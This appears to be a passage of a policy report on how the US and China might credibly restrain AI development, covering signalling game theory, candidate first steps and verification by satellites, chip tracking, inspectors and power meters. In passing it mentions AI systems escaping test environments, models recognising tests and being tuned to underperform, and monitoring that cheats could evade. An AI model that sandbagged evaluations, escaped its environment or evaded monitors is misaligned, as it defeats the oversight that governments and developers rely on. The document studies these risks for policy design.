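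Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and paid them according to their results. They randomly assigned each player a type and told players the odds that their partner was benign. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when the stakes were highest. Players' trust also rose more after cooperation at higher stakes. As Kydd had predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

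Participants in the experiment cooperated much less often than Kydd's model implied. When trust started at one third, 60% to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at intermediate stakes. These results don't support Kydd's argument that initial distrust need not prevent reassurance. A well-chosen opening step would probably improve the odds of cooperation between Washington and Beijing, but by less than his model predicts.

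### An example with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing initially sees a 40% chance that Washington is sincere, meaning that it would keep to its limit as long as Beijing matched it. Washington then issues the statement. Beijing thinks a sincere government would issue a warning 90% of the time, and an insincere one would do so 60% of the time, to slow Beijing down or to impress it.

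Suppose that 40 of 100 governments in Washington's position are sincere and 60 are not, and that 36 of each kind issue a warning. Half of the governments that warn are then sincere, so a warning raises Beijing's confidence that Washington is sincere from 40% to 50%.

Beijing also thinks a sincere government would take an opening step only 70% of the time, because its companies or legislature might prevent it, and an insincere one 10% of the time. Of the same 100 governments, 28 sincere and six insincere ones take the step. Since 28 of those 34 are sincere, the step raises Beijing's trust from 40% to about 82%.

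Whether 82% is enough depends on what Beijing stands to gain. The table shows its payoffs.

| Beijing's choice | If Washington restrains itself | If Washington races |
|---|---|---|
| Match the restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that Washington is sincere. Matching is worth 4*p* to Beijing on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so matching is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. After a bare warning, Beijing expects 2 points from matching and 2.5 from racing, so it races. An opening step raises those expected payoffs to about 3.3 and 2.8, so Beijing matches.

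A warning alone looks even worse once Beijing realises that Washington could have taken a step of restraint and didn't. If warning and restraint are independent choices for each type of government, about 11 of the 36 sincere governments that warn take no step, compared with about 32 of the 36 insincere ones. Beijing's trust in Washington then falls to 25%, well below where it started. A warning and a step together raise it to about 88%.

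These results depend heavily on the assumption that insincere governments seldom restrain themselves. If they took the step more than about 23% of the time, the step alone would leave trust below two thirds. Patell and Guest cast doubt on this assumption by arguing that a leader who hopes to dominate rivals has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack in the meantime. Such a leader would willingly spend money or effort to look restrained, then wait for a chance to dominate. They conclude that spending either up front cannot distinguish a peaceful leader from one seeking dominance.

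A limit on development is better evidence of sincerity, because an aggressive leader would be giving up some of the advantage it wanted to exploit. But if that leader were seven months ahead, it could wait 30 days and still keep most of its lead. It would refuse only a limit that cut noticeably into its lead, and such a limit would also be more dangerous for a sincere leader.

A sincere government may also be replaced by one that races. If Beijing, in the example, sees a one-in-five chance of that, its trust falls from 82% to about 66%, just short of what it needs. Carla Freeman's doubts about American consistency suggest that the chance may be higher.

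### When racing pays too well

If the disclosure is so impressive that Beijing expects a lasting advantage from racing while Washington holds back, the payoff of racing against a restrained partner rises from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, while matching is still worth 4*p*. Even if Beijing were certain that Washington was sincere, it would get 5 points from racing and only 4 from matching, so no level of trust would be enough to make it match. Beijing would then have the preferences of the hostile state in Kydd's model, although it may bear Washington no more ill will than before.

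Smaller increases in the payoff of racing alone also matter. With trust at 82%, the opening step stops working once that payoff rises above about 3.6.

Once the prize is this large, Beijing will hold back only if it expects Washington to catch it racing and respond. Suppose both sides collect their payoffs every month. Beijing gains one extra point for each month it races in secret while Washington keeps to its limit. When Washington finds out and resumes racing, Beijing gets 2 points a month instead of 4. Beijing ends up worse off from one month of secret racing if more than half a month of open racing follows, but from a year of it only if more than six months follow. The prospect of these losses also deters Beijing only if it cares about those later months. And the calculation may understate Beijing's incentive to race, because it assumes that Beijing keeps no lasting lead from its secret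 work.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model of two competing firms, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. When that risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When it is high, only pacing is stable, and in between, either can be stable. Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their internal models before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Monitoring has drawbacks, but a leader needs it after telling its rivals how much there is to gain from AI.

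### What to disclose and what to leave out

The disclosure should make racing alone look less attractive, and evidence of danger can do this if the danger is shared. A state that lost control of a very capable AI system would suffer along with everyone else, so winning the race would be worth less. Suppose Beijing accepts this and subtracts one point from every outcome in which at least one side races. The table shows how much trust it would then need before matching restraint, if mutual restraint is still worth 4.

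| What Beijing concludes | Racing alone | Both racing | Restraint alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Racing endangers everyone | 2 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Racing brings a decisive advantage | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Both | 4 | 1 | −1 | 100% |

A disclosure that conveys both the danger and the advantage leaves Beijing needing complete certainty, so the evidence of danger has to be stronger to offset the evidence of advantage. An impressive disclosure can also make Beijing more afraid of being the only one to show restraint. If the payoff from restraint alone were −2 instead of 0, with all else equal, the trust Beijing needed would rise from 67% to 80%.

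Several writers think the risk of losing control of AI changes states' incentives to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) considers states that see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It argues that they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to cooperate if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lowers the payoff for racing against a restrained opponent for the same reason. Its payoff table gives this outcome 3 points, the same as mutual restraint, so a state gains nothing by racing while its rival holds back.

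These arguments work only if the rival believes in the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assigns a 15% risk of catastrophe to a state that races, based on surveys of researchers, and varies how bad the states think a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If both think it bad enough, a mutual pause is stable. If only the leader does, the result can be what the paper calls Subversion, where the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard, who is less afraid, races to overtake it. A government that alarmed its own public but not Beijing would risk this outcome.

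Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more inclined to race when they are sure superintelligence is possible. Proof that automated AI research works would make them more sure, even if it didn't hint at a military advantage.

A government that warns of AI acceleration also confirms that it is happening, but it can choose which evidence to disclose. It would probably help most to disclose failures, such as AI systems that escaped their test environments or attempts at oversight that did not work, and experiments that Chinese laboratories could repeat on their own models. If those laboratories found the same problems, Beijing would not need to take Washington's word for the danger. Records of how much faster research has become would help less, and demonstrations of new military uses would be the worst choice.

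A government might also explain why it expects any advantage to be short-lived. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention analysts who think spies would soon erase a lead, and James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. But they warn that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments will probably disagree about the balance of power. Washington can't control what Beijing concludes or hide the productivity figures that American companies have already published, and leaving those figures out of an official statement might look evasive.

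### Would Beijing see restraint at all?

A rival can also misread a genuine sacrifice. In May 1956, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million, having announced a cut of 640,000 the previous August. Its large army was its main military advantage in Europe, so cutting it should have been a credible sign of restraint. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) recounts that American officials were unimpressed. President Eisenhower thought the Soviets were copying American reductions. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought they needed the men for farms and factories, and intelligence analysts expected the smaller army to fight better on a nuclear battlefield. None of them knew how large the Soviet army was, so they could not tell how much of a sacrifice the cut was.

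People may be slower to believe good news about an adversary. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as hostile, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun used the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to show that people interpret costly signals in line with what they already believe. Both studies are of the American public, so they are only indirect evidence about officials in Beijing, although the officials of 1956 reacted in much the same way.

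Chinese officials could attribute an American slowdown to a shortage of chips or money, or to a failed training run. Announcing the limit before it takes effect, as GRIT requires, makes these explanations less plausible. So does binding every laboratory from the same date, since they are unlikely to all suffer setbacks at once. Washington could also let outsiders see that computing power was idle. It should be careful, because stronger proof that it could go faster may also make racing look more rewarding. Showing idle computers is a safer way to prove strength than demonstrating what the next model can do.

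Bowen thinks American officials believed Soviet gestures when they saw the Soviet leader risk his political position. They took the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988 seriously because Khrushchev and Gorbachev were defying their own military. The 1956 case gives this theory only limited support. It fits better with the idea that officials judged the gesture by what they already thought of the Soviet Union. If Bowen is right, loud opposition from AI companies and Congress would make an American limit more credible, but it could also make the limit look temporary. In 1988, American officials took the troop cuts seriously but did not revise their view of Soviet intentions, because they feared that hardliners would overthrow Gorbachev.

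The suspicion that Washington wants to freeze its lead is harder to dispel, because it may be correct. If both countries delay their work by the same number of days, China stays behind, so mutual restraint may be worth less to Beijing than the 4 points in the example. If it were worth 3.5 points, Beijing would need 80% trust before it matched the first step, and at 3 points it would need complete certainty. Proof of sincerity doesn't help much here, since Washington could sincerely intend to slow down and still be determined to stay ahead.

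A more acceptable arrangement might resemble the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader stops and waits once it is far enough beyond what safety research can handle, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. By that standard, a China that kept developing AI during an American pause would not necessarily be cheating. Washington is unlikely to offer so much, but it could propose a limit that applies only once a country's AI reaches a certain level of capability, which would let China continue until it got there. Beijing would find this offer easier to believe because it would use up part of the American lead.

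## Which AI measures could serve as a visible and reversible first step?

Washington could safely go first only with a limit it could lift within weeks, and Beijing would match that limit only if it could tell whether Washington was keeping to it. Few limits on AI development meet both conditions. Foreigners can see large data centres and their power lines, but they can't see the software inside, where AI acceleration happens. The best first step is probably to postpone a large training run at a site that foreigners can inspect. Some other limits would slow acceleration more directly, but nobody outside the laboratories could check them.

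### Six tests for an opening step

The Cold War cases and the theory of costly signals suggest six tests:

- The rival can observe the step. A limit passes if the rival would probably notice within weeks that the announcer had broken it.
- It costs the announcer something, so a government that planned to race would be reluctant to take it.
- The announcer can undo it within weeks if the rival exploits it.
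- The rival has an equivalent to offer, whether the same measure or another of similar weight.
- It leaves the announcer secure, with enough of its lead to recover if the rival doesn't respond.
- It reveals no dangerous know-how, such as methods that would help the rival speed up its own AI research.

Some of these tests conflict. A step that gives up more is more convincing but leaves the announcer less secure. A step the announcer can quickly undo is safer for it but, as the Cold War cases suggest, reassures the rival less. A notice period might help. If American law required three weeks' public notice before the government lifted a limit, Washington could still change course within a month, and Beijing would have some warning. But notice protects the rival only against open withdrawal, so the rival must also be able to see what the announcer is doing to guard against secret cheating.

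### What a rival can see from outside

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. That many chips are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 Nvidia H100s draw about 10 megawatts. They would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but would need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so this one would stand out in satellite images. One program that searches such images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

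Smaller AI data centres are hard to distinguish from ordinary facilities. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records can't show that a site is running AI chips, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

Chip sales can also be traced. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. They conclude that a government trying hard to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and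 intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A rival can use all of this to estimate how much computing power a country has and when it adds more. But the rival cannot see the algorithms, how a company divides its chips between customers and research, or what its unreleased models are doing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists the division of computing power among many facts about automated research that companies mostly keep to themselves. When OpenAI moved most of its Astra models' computing power to other models in August 2026, the company's total use barely changed.

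### Limits on research and training

A cap on compute (computing power) for AI-run research would limit the share of a laboratory's chips that AI agents could use to design and run experiments. The laboratory could use the rest to serve customers, support research led by people, or work on safety. IFP describes a similar form of pacing in which, once automated research crossed a preset risk threshold, companies would shift chips and staff toward new applications of existing AI or toward making further automation safer.

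This cap acts more directly on acceleration than the other measures, and a laboratory could lift it in an afternoon. A laboratory could also break it just as easily, and overhead imagery would not reveal the violation. Regulators would have to decide what counts as AI-run research when a person sets the goal and an agent does everything else. The two governments might also disagree about whether the cap is fair. If American laboratories had five times as many chips as Chinese ones, a 20% cap on both sides would still leave the Americans with five times as much AI-run research.

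Anthropic's chief executive wants American law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, during which a laboratory would test a much stronger new model while older models continued to help build the next one. If a laboratory produced such a model every six months and would normally use it for research immediately, a 90-day wait would leave the older model doing this work for half of each cycle.

The American government could probably enforce a wait at home, where IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough without new technology. But a foreign government would find the wait almost impossible to check, because it would rarely know when a model had finished training, and the laboratory could run that model on a handful of chips. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure anyone either because, as Barnett explains, training leaves copies on many chips, and nobody yet knows how to prove that every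 copy is gone.

Chinese laboratories could easily offer a wait of the same length, but it might not be an equal sacrifice. If Chan is right that Beijing cares more about applying AI than about reaching the frontier, China would give up less by agreeing.

Postponing one large training run gives outsiders more to look at. The government would name the site and the planned start date, then delay the run by perhaps 30 days. Satellites could confirm that the site exists and gives off heat, but chips serving customers also produce heat, so this wouldn't show whether the run had started. To make the delay visible, the government could switch the chips off or let foreign inspectors monitor what they do. Barnett mentions having inspectors from rival states confirm that chips have no power, but only as a last resort, because the chips would then earn nothing. The lost income would be much smaller for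 one site over one month than for a whole country.

A postponement also takes effect before the stronger model exists, so nobody has to account for copies of it. But Beijing might doubt that the laboratory had meant to start on the date it gave, just as Reagan doubted that the Soviet test moratorium was a real sacrifice. A public schedule and a building full of new chips would make the claim more believable. The laboratory might also train the model elsewhere, or spread the work over several sites. And its AI agents could spend the month improving the training method, so the delay might set it back less than 30 days.

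### A ceiling on new data-centre power

A government could cap the national total of AI data centres and refuse to connect any more to the grid. This is the easiest limit for a rival to observe, since large sites take many months to build and need permits, substations and cooling equipment. But it is a poor first step. Companies could still use their existing chips for research, and could replace them with newer ones that compute more per watt. The cap would have its main effect a year or more later, when the unbuilt data centres would have opened, and by then the government couldn't make up for the lost construction in a few weeks.

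A ceiling would also hold back uses of AI unrelated to acceleration. IFP cites a recently proposed ban on data centres as an example of the draconian policy that might result if governments don't plan ahead. Chinese laboratories may have more trouble getting advanced chips than electricity, so Beijing could perhaps accept a ceiling without giving up much.

A ceiling might be more useful later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasted, the less time a country that cheated would need to pull ahead, and the harder the pause would be to sustain. Limiting new construction would slow this change.

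### Letting outsiders see more

Embedded evaluators could read the records of how a laboratory uses its chips, test unreleased models, and check whether a new model was already helping with research, none of which satellites can do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites as a precedent the American nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Amodei includes embedded evaluators among his five principles for American AI legislation.

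It is hard to decide whom the evaluators should work for. Beijing would have little reason to believe American evaluators who reported to Washington, while Chinese evaluators inside an American laboratory could learn its methods. Algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, so they are hard to protect from anyone with broad access. Evaluators from a third country who reported only whether the laboratory had kept to the limit would reduce both problems. The laboratory could end their access in a day, but they would keep whatever they had learned.

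China may also struggle to offer an equivalent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many Chinese ministries and agencies with a stake in AI but finds that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It is only slightly less critical of the United States, where a June 2026 executive order began to set up a classified evaluation process that is voluntary and incomplete.

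Declaring data-centre locations and internal capabilities would be a smaller sacrifice. Barnett recommends that the United States and China exchange this information to prepare for later inspections and to help each judge how close the other is to dangerous AI. Each country could check the other's list of sites against its own satellite images, and a large data centre missing from the list would then count as evidence of bad faith.

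Capabilities are harder to confirm. A laboratory could report an older model's results or tune its best model to do badly, and Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An honest report might also make racing look more rewarding. The risk of helping rivals technically seems smaller. IFP thinks most frontier companies in both countries already understand the industry's general technical measurements, so publishing them would change little. The government could stop updating its declarations at any time, but it couldn't take back what it had already disclosed.

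Sharing safety research would also be permanent. American laboratories could publish their methods for monitoring agents and describe cases in which those methods failed. Chinese researchers could try the methods on their own models, so this step needs no inspectors. In Gan's illustrative example, two countries would have reason to keep to a mutual pause for about 19 months, and matched safety research extends this to 25.5 months. But the announcer gives up almost nothing by publishing, and some safety methods also make models more useful. It would have to leave out any finding that could also be used to speed up research or to hack. Sharing would work best alongside a real limit, as one of the steps in other fields that Osgood recommended.

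### Easing a chip control

The United States could let China have a set number of advanced chips that it now withholds. Beijing would not need to verify anything, since it would have the chips. Washington would give up something it values and face fierce opposition at home.

However, this step would narrow the American lead by speeding up China, without slowing the United States, and both sides would remain free to race. Washington could stop issuing licences, but it could not recover chips already delivered. China would probably have to respond in a different field, because it has no comparable control over American laboratories.

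Renting advanced chips to Chinese companies would be safer than selling them. American rules now restrict both exports of these chips and remote access to them. If Washington relaxed the rules for a fixed number of chips in a third country, Chinese companies could use them over the internet, and the host could cut off access the same day. Barnett favours remote access because it keeps chips in a small number of large data centres, where governments could later monitor them.

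### How the measures compare

The entries in this table are judgements, and some depend on details. For example, waiting is safe only if the leader has a large enough lead.

| Measure | Rival can see it | Costs the announcer | Undone within weeks | Rival has an equivalent | Announcer stays secure | Reveals no know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute for AI-run research | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but shares favor the larger side | If brief | Yes |
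| Wait of 60 to 90 days | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the lead is long enough | Yes |
| Postponing a training run | Yes, with inspectors; otherwise partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if brief | Yes |
| Ceiling on new power | Yes | Yes, but later | No | Partly | Less so over time | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly | A little | Yes | Not yet in China | Yes | Only with strict reporting rules |
| Declaring sites and capabilities | Sites only | A little | No | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
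| Sharing safety research | Yes | Very little | No | Yes | Yes | Only with careful selection |
| Easing a chip control | Yes | Yes | Rented chips only | Only in another field | Partly | Yes |

The cap and the wait fail mainly because the rival can't see them. Better methods of verification could therefore make them much more useful.

### Methods that could narrow the gap

In the simplest check, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could begin doing this immediately, provided the inspectors get physical access. Counting the chips does not show what they compute.

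Chip location checks would reduce the number of site visits needed. In a ping-based system, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends combining this method with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It estimates that the cost would be manageable but warns of significant shortcomings.

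In March 2026, an industry group that includes Nvidia called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A congressman later said Nvidia had privately told him it could be done (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking tool (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The tool judges location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia built it to support American export controls, and Beijing would hardly accept an American company's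 data as proof of American restraint.

To learn what chips are doing, a rival would need equipment that both governments had examined. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log their activity, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

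Inspectors could use power meters to check a laboratory's records of chip use. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors estimate from the meters that the chips were busy the whole time, but the laboratory's records account for only 6.5 million chip-hours. The missing 700,000 would be enough to run nearly 1,000 chips all month on undeclared work. Real measurements would be less exact, so inspectors could not treat a gap of a few percent as proof of undeclared work.

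The laboratory might also lie about what the chips did during the hours it declared. Inspectors could check this by rerunning a random sample of its recorded tasks on a separate trusted computer and comparing the results. If 1% of the records were false, and a rerun always exposed a false record, 300 random reruns would catch at least one about 95% of the time. The trusted computer could report only whether the results matched, so the inspectors wouldn't need to see the laboratory's code or data. The method can't reveal work on a cluster that the inspectors don't know about.

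These technical methods exist mostly as small pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its trial of network taps and reruns on a single rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. IFP wrote in August 2026 that none of the main technologies was mature and that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide worked on them.

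| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | In use |
| Sales and ownership records | Who owns most chips | In use, with large gaps |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are, and whether they are on | Ready once the host agrees |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that someone knows about and reveals | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
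| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | In limited commercial use |
| Power meters and network taps | What kind of work chips are doing | Pilots |
| Rerunning recorded tasks | Whether declared work is the work done | Pilots |
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip ran | Basic versions common, but not yet secure enough |
| AI inspectors that read secret records and report only a verdict | Whether a laboratory broke a rule | Not mature |

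Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats could get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. An American government acting in 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on satellites and people.

### What promises about use can contribute

*Demonstrating Restraint* studies promises about how a country will use AI. Rivals may doubt such promises, partly because a penalty that looks severe today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest sort the possible remedies by how they work. A government can tie its hands by raising the penalty for breaking a promise, for example by making the promise publicly and risking its reputation. It can incur a reducible cost, giving up something now that it recovers by keeping the promise. More ambitiously, it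 can offer a foreclosure guarantee, which makes breaking the promise impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Patell and Guest consider this extremely hard to verify, because a rival would have to confirm that every known system behaved as promised and that there were no secret ones.

Their nearer-term proposals include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, giving Congress more control over first strikes, and allowing more oversight of secret weapons programmes. They think several such measures together might reassure a rival that was unsure whether the United States could or would dominate it. If the rival was certain of both, the measures would probably not be enough.

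Most of these proposals would not help with a limit on development. A rule about first strikes, for example, would not show how fast a laboratory is working. But some of the paper's mechanisms would suit such a limit, and one might work better for this than for its original purpose.

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This might come too late as a penalty for aggression, because a dominant United States could perhaps do without the chips or take them back by force. A breach of a development limit would probably happen earlier, while the chips still mattered. The share of chips held abroad would have to be large, because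 a country with a million chips at home and 50,000 abroad would be risking less than 5% of its computing power. The host would also need a way to detect a breach, and the American models on those chips would be easier to steal.

Washington could also ease a chip control on the condition that it returns automatically if inspectors report a Chinese breach. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar rule. Any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic rule would make the concession easier to reverse, since no official would have to decide to withdraw it in the middle of a crisis. But a mistaken report could end a limit that both sides were respecting.

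Hardware that prevents chips from doing certain kinds of work would be the strongest mechanism for either purpose. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the necessary technology could take several years.

### Why the most relevant limits are the hardest to see

A secret project doesn't need a large site to make progress. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 of these chips. A laboratory could therefore do valuable research with less than a thousandth of the computing power that outsiders can expect to detect.

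Many ideas that work well on a few chips fail in larger models, so researchers need bigger experiments to find out which ones deserve attention, and a large training run to benefit fully from them. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code of every run at a monitored site. A cheat could still discover new methods in secret, but would then have trouble using them on its largest clusters.

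Automation weakens this protection. When people do the research, a secret project has to recruit from a group that Scher puts at perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and others would notice if leading researchers disappeared. Assigning AI agents to a secret project creates no such absence, and the agents don't become whistleblowers in the way an employee might. As AI systems do more of the research, a government has more need to limit it, but its rival is less able to verify the limit.

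Better algorithms also shrink the visible part. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. Its training could then fit in a data centre near the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

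Barnett concludes that governments should prepare now, even if they don't yet want to restrain AI. He recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and developing monitors that could withstand attacks by a state. He also wants AI companies to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips. None of this would halt development, and most of it would also be useful for a milder limit. Scher acknowledges that governments could abuse such systems to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

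As a first step, Washington could postpone a training run at one named site for 30 days, leave the chips there switched off, and invite Chinese or third-country inspectors to count them and meter their power. It could also forbid every American laboratory to use new models for AI research during the same period. Beijing could check the idle site within days, but it would have to take the rule about new models largely on trust, with some help from evaluators' reports and the chance that an employee would expose a breach. Washington should admit this in the announcement, because Chinese experts would know that nobody could yet verify such a rule.

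## How long could a leading country hold back before being overtaken?

A leading country that stopped improving its AI would probably stay ahead for longer than its raw lead, because a follower that learns from the leader has less to learn as it gets closer. A raw lead of six months might give the leader about a year, according to the central case in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model by Texas A&M economist Gan. Most of the model's inputs are assumptions, so it is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for predicting a date.

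### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

In the model, the follower advances by an amount *a* each month through its own research. It also picks up ideas from the leader, for example by using algorithms the leader discovered or distilling the leader's models. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks each month by *a* + δG, where G is whatever gap remains. Own research contributes the same amount every month, while diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows. After *t* months the gap is

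G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

and it reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

T* is the catch-up time. The ratio *u* compares what the follower was gaining from diffusion with what it was gaining from its own research when the leader halted.

The raw lead is shorter than the catch-up time. A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at *a* + δG₀ a month, and at that speed it would close the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The ratio of the catch-up time to the raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. This is close to 1 if the follower relies on its own research, and it reaches 2 when *u* is about 3.9, where diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress.

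In an example with a raw lead of six months and a gap set at 100 points, both countries were gaining 16.7 points a month before the halt. The follower got 13.3 of its points from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, so δ is 13.3%.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
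| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

After six months, the follower still has 31 points to go and is moving at less than half its original speed. It needs another six months to catch up.

Gan took the figure of a year from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The group put the American raw lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from these judgements to find how much diffusion they imply. In the fuller version of the model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion would account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly, and the catch-up time depends heavily on it. The next table applies the formula to other cases.

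| Raw lead | No diffusion | Half of progress from diffusion | 80% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 months |
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months |
| 8 months | 8.0 months | 11.1 months | 16.1 months |

Independent tests broadly support the assumed raw lead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The lag looked more like two months on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so a developer could not have tuned a model to them.

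The gap looked smaller in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged a Chinese model released in June to be similar overall to an American one from the previous December, and similar in hacking ability to one from February. That implies a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that another Chinese model had "all but erased" the American lead. But the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

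A lead of four to eight months therefore seems a fair range, which includes Epoch AI's average of seven. All these tests compare models that companies have released or are about to release, so an American laboratory with a much stronger unreleased model would have a longer lead than the tests show.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if its speed, ν, is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If ν is steady, the gap settles toward (ν − *a*)/δ. When ν is greater than *a*, the follower stops gaining before it draws level, because diffusion weakens as the gap narrows while the leader keeps moving. The follower eventually overtakes if ν is less than *a*, unless the leader finishes first.

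In the example above, the leader could slow from 16.7 points a month to 3.4 and never fall behind. But it would have almost no lead left, and so would lose most of the time it would have to react to a surprise. If it moved at half its old speed, its lead would settle at about 37 points, which the follower could close in just under seven months if the leader then halted.

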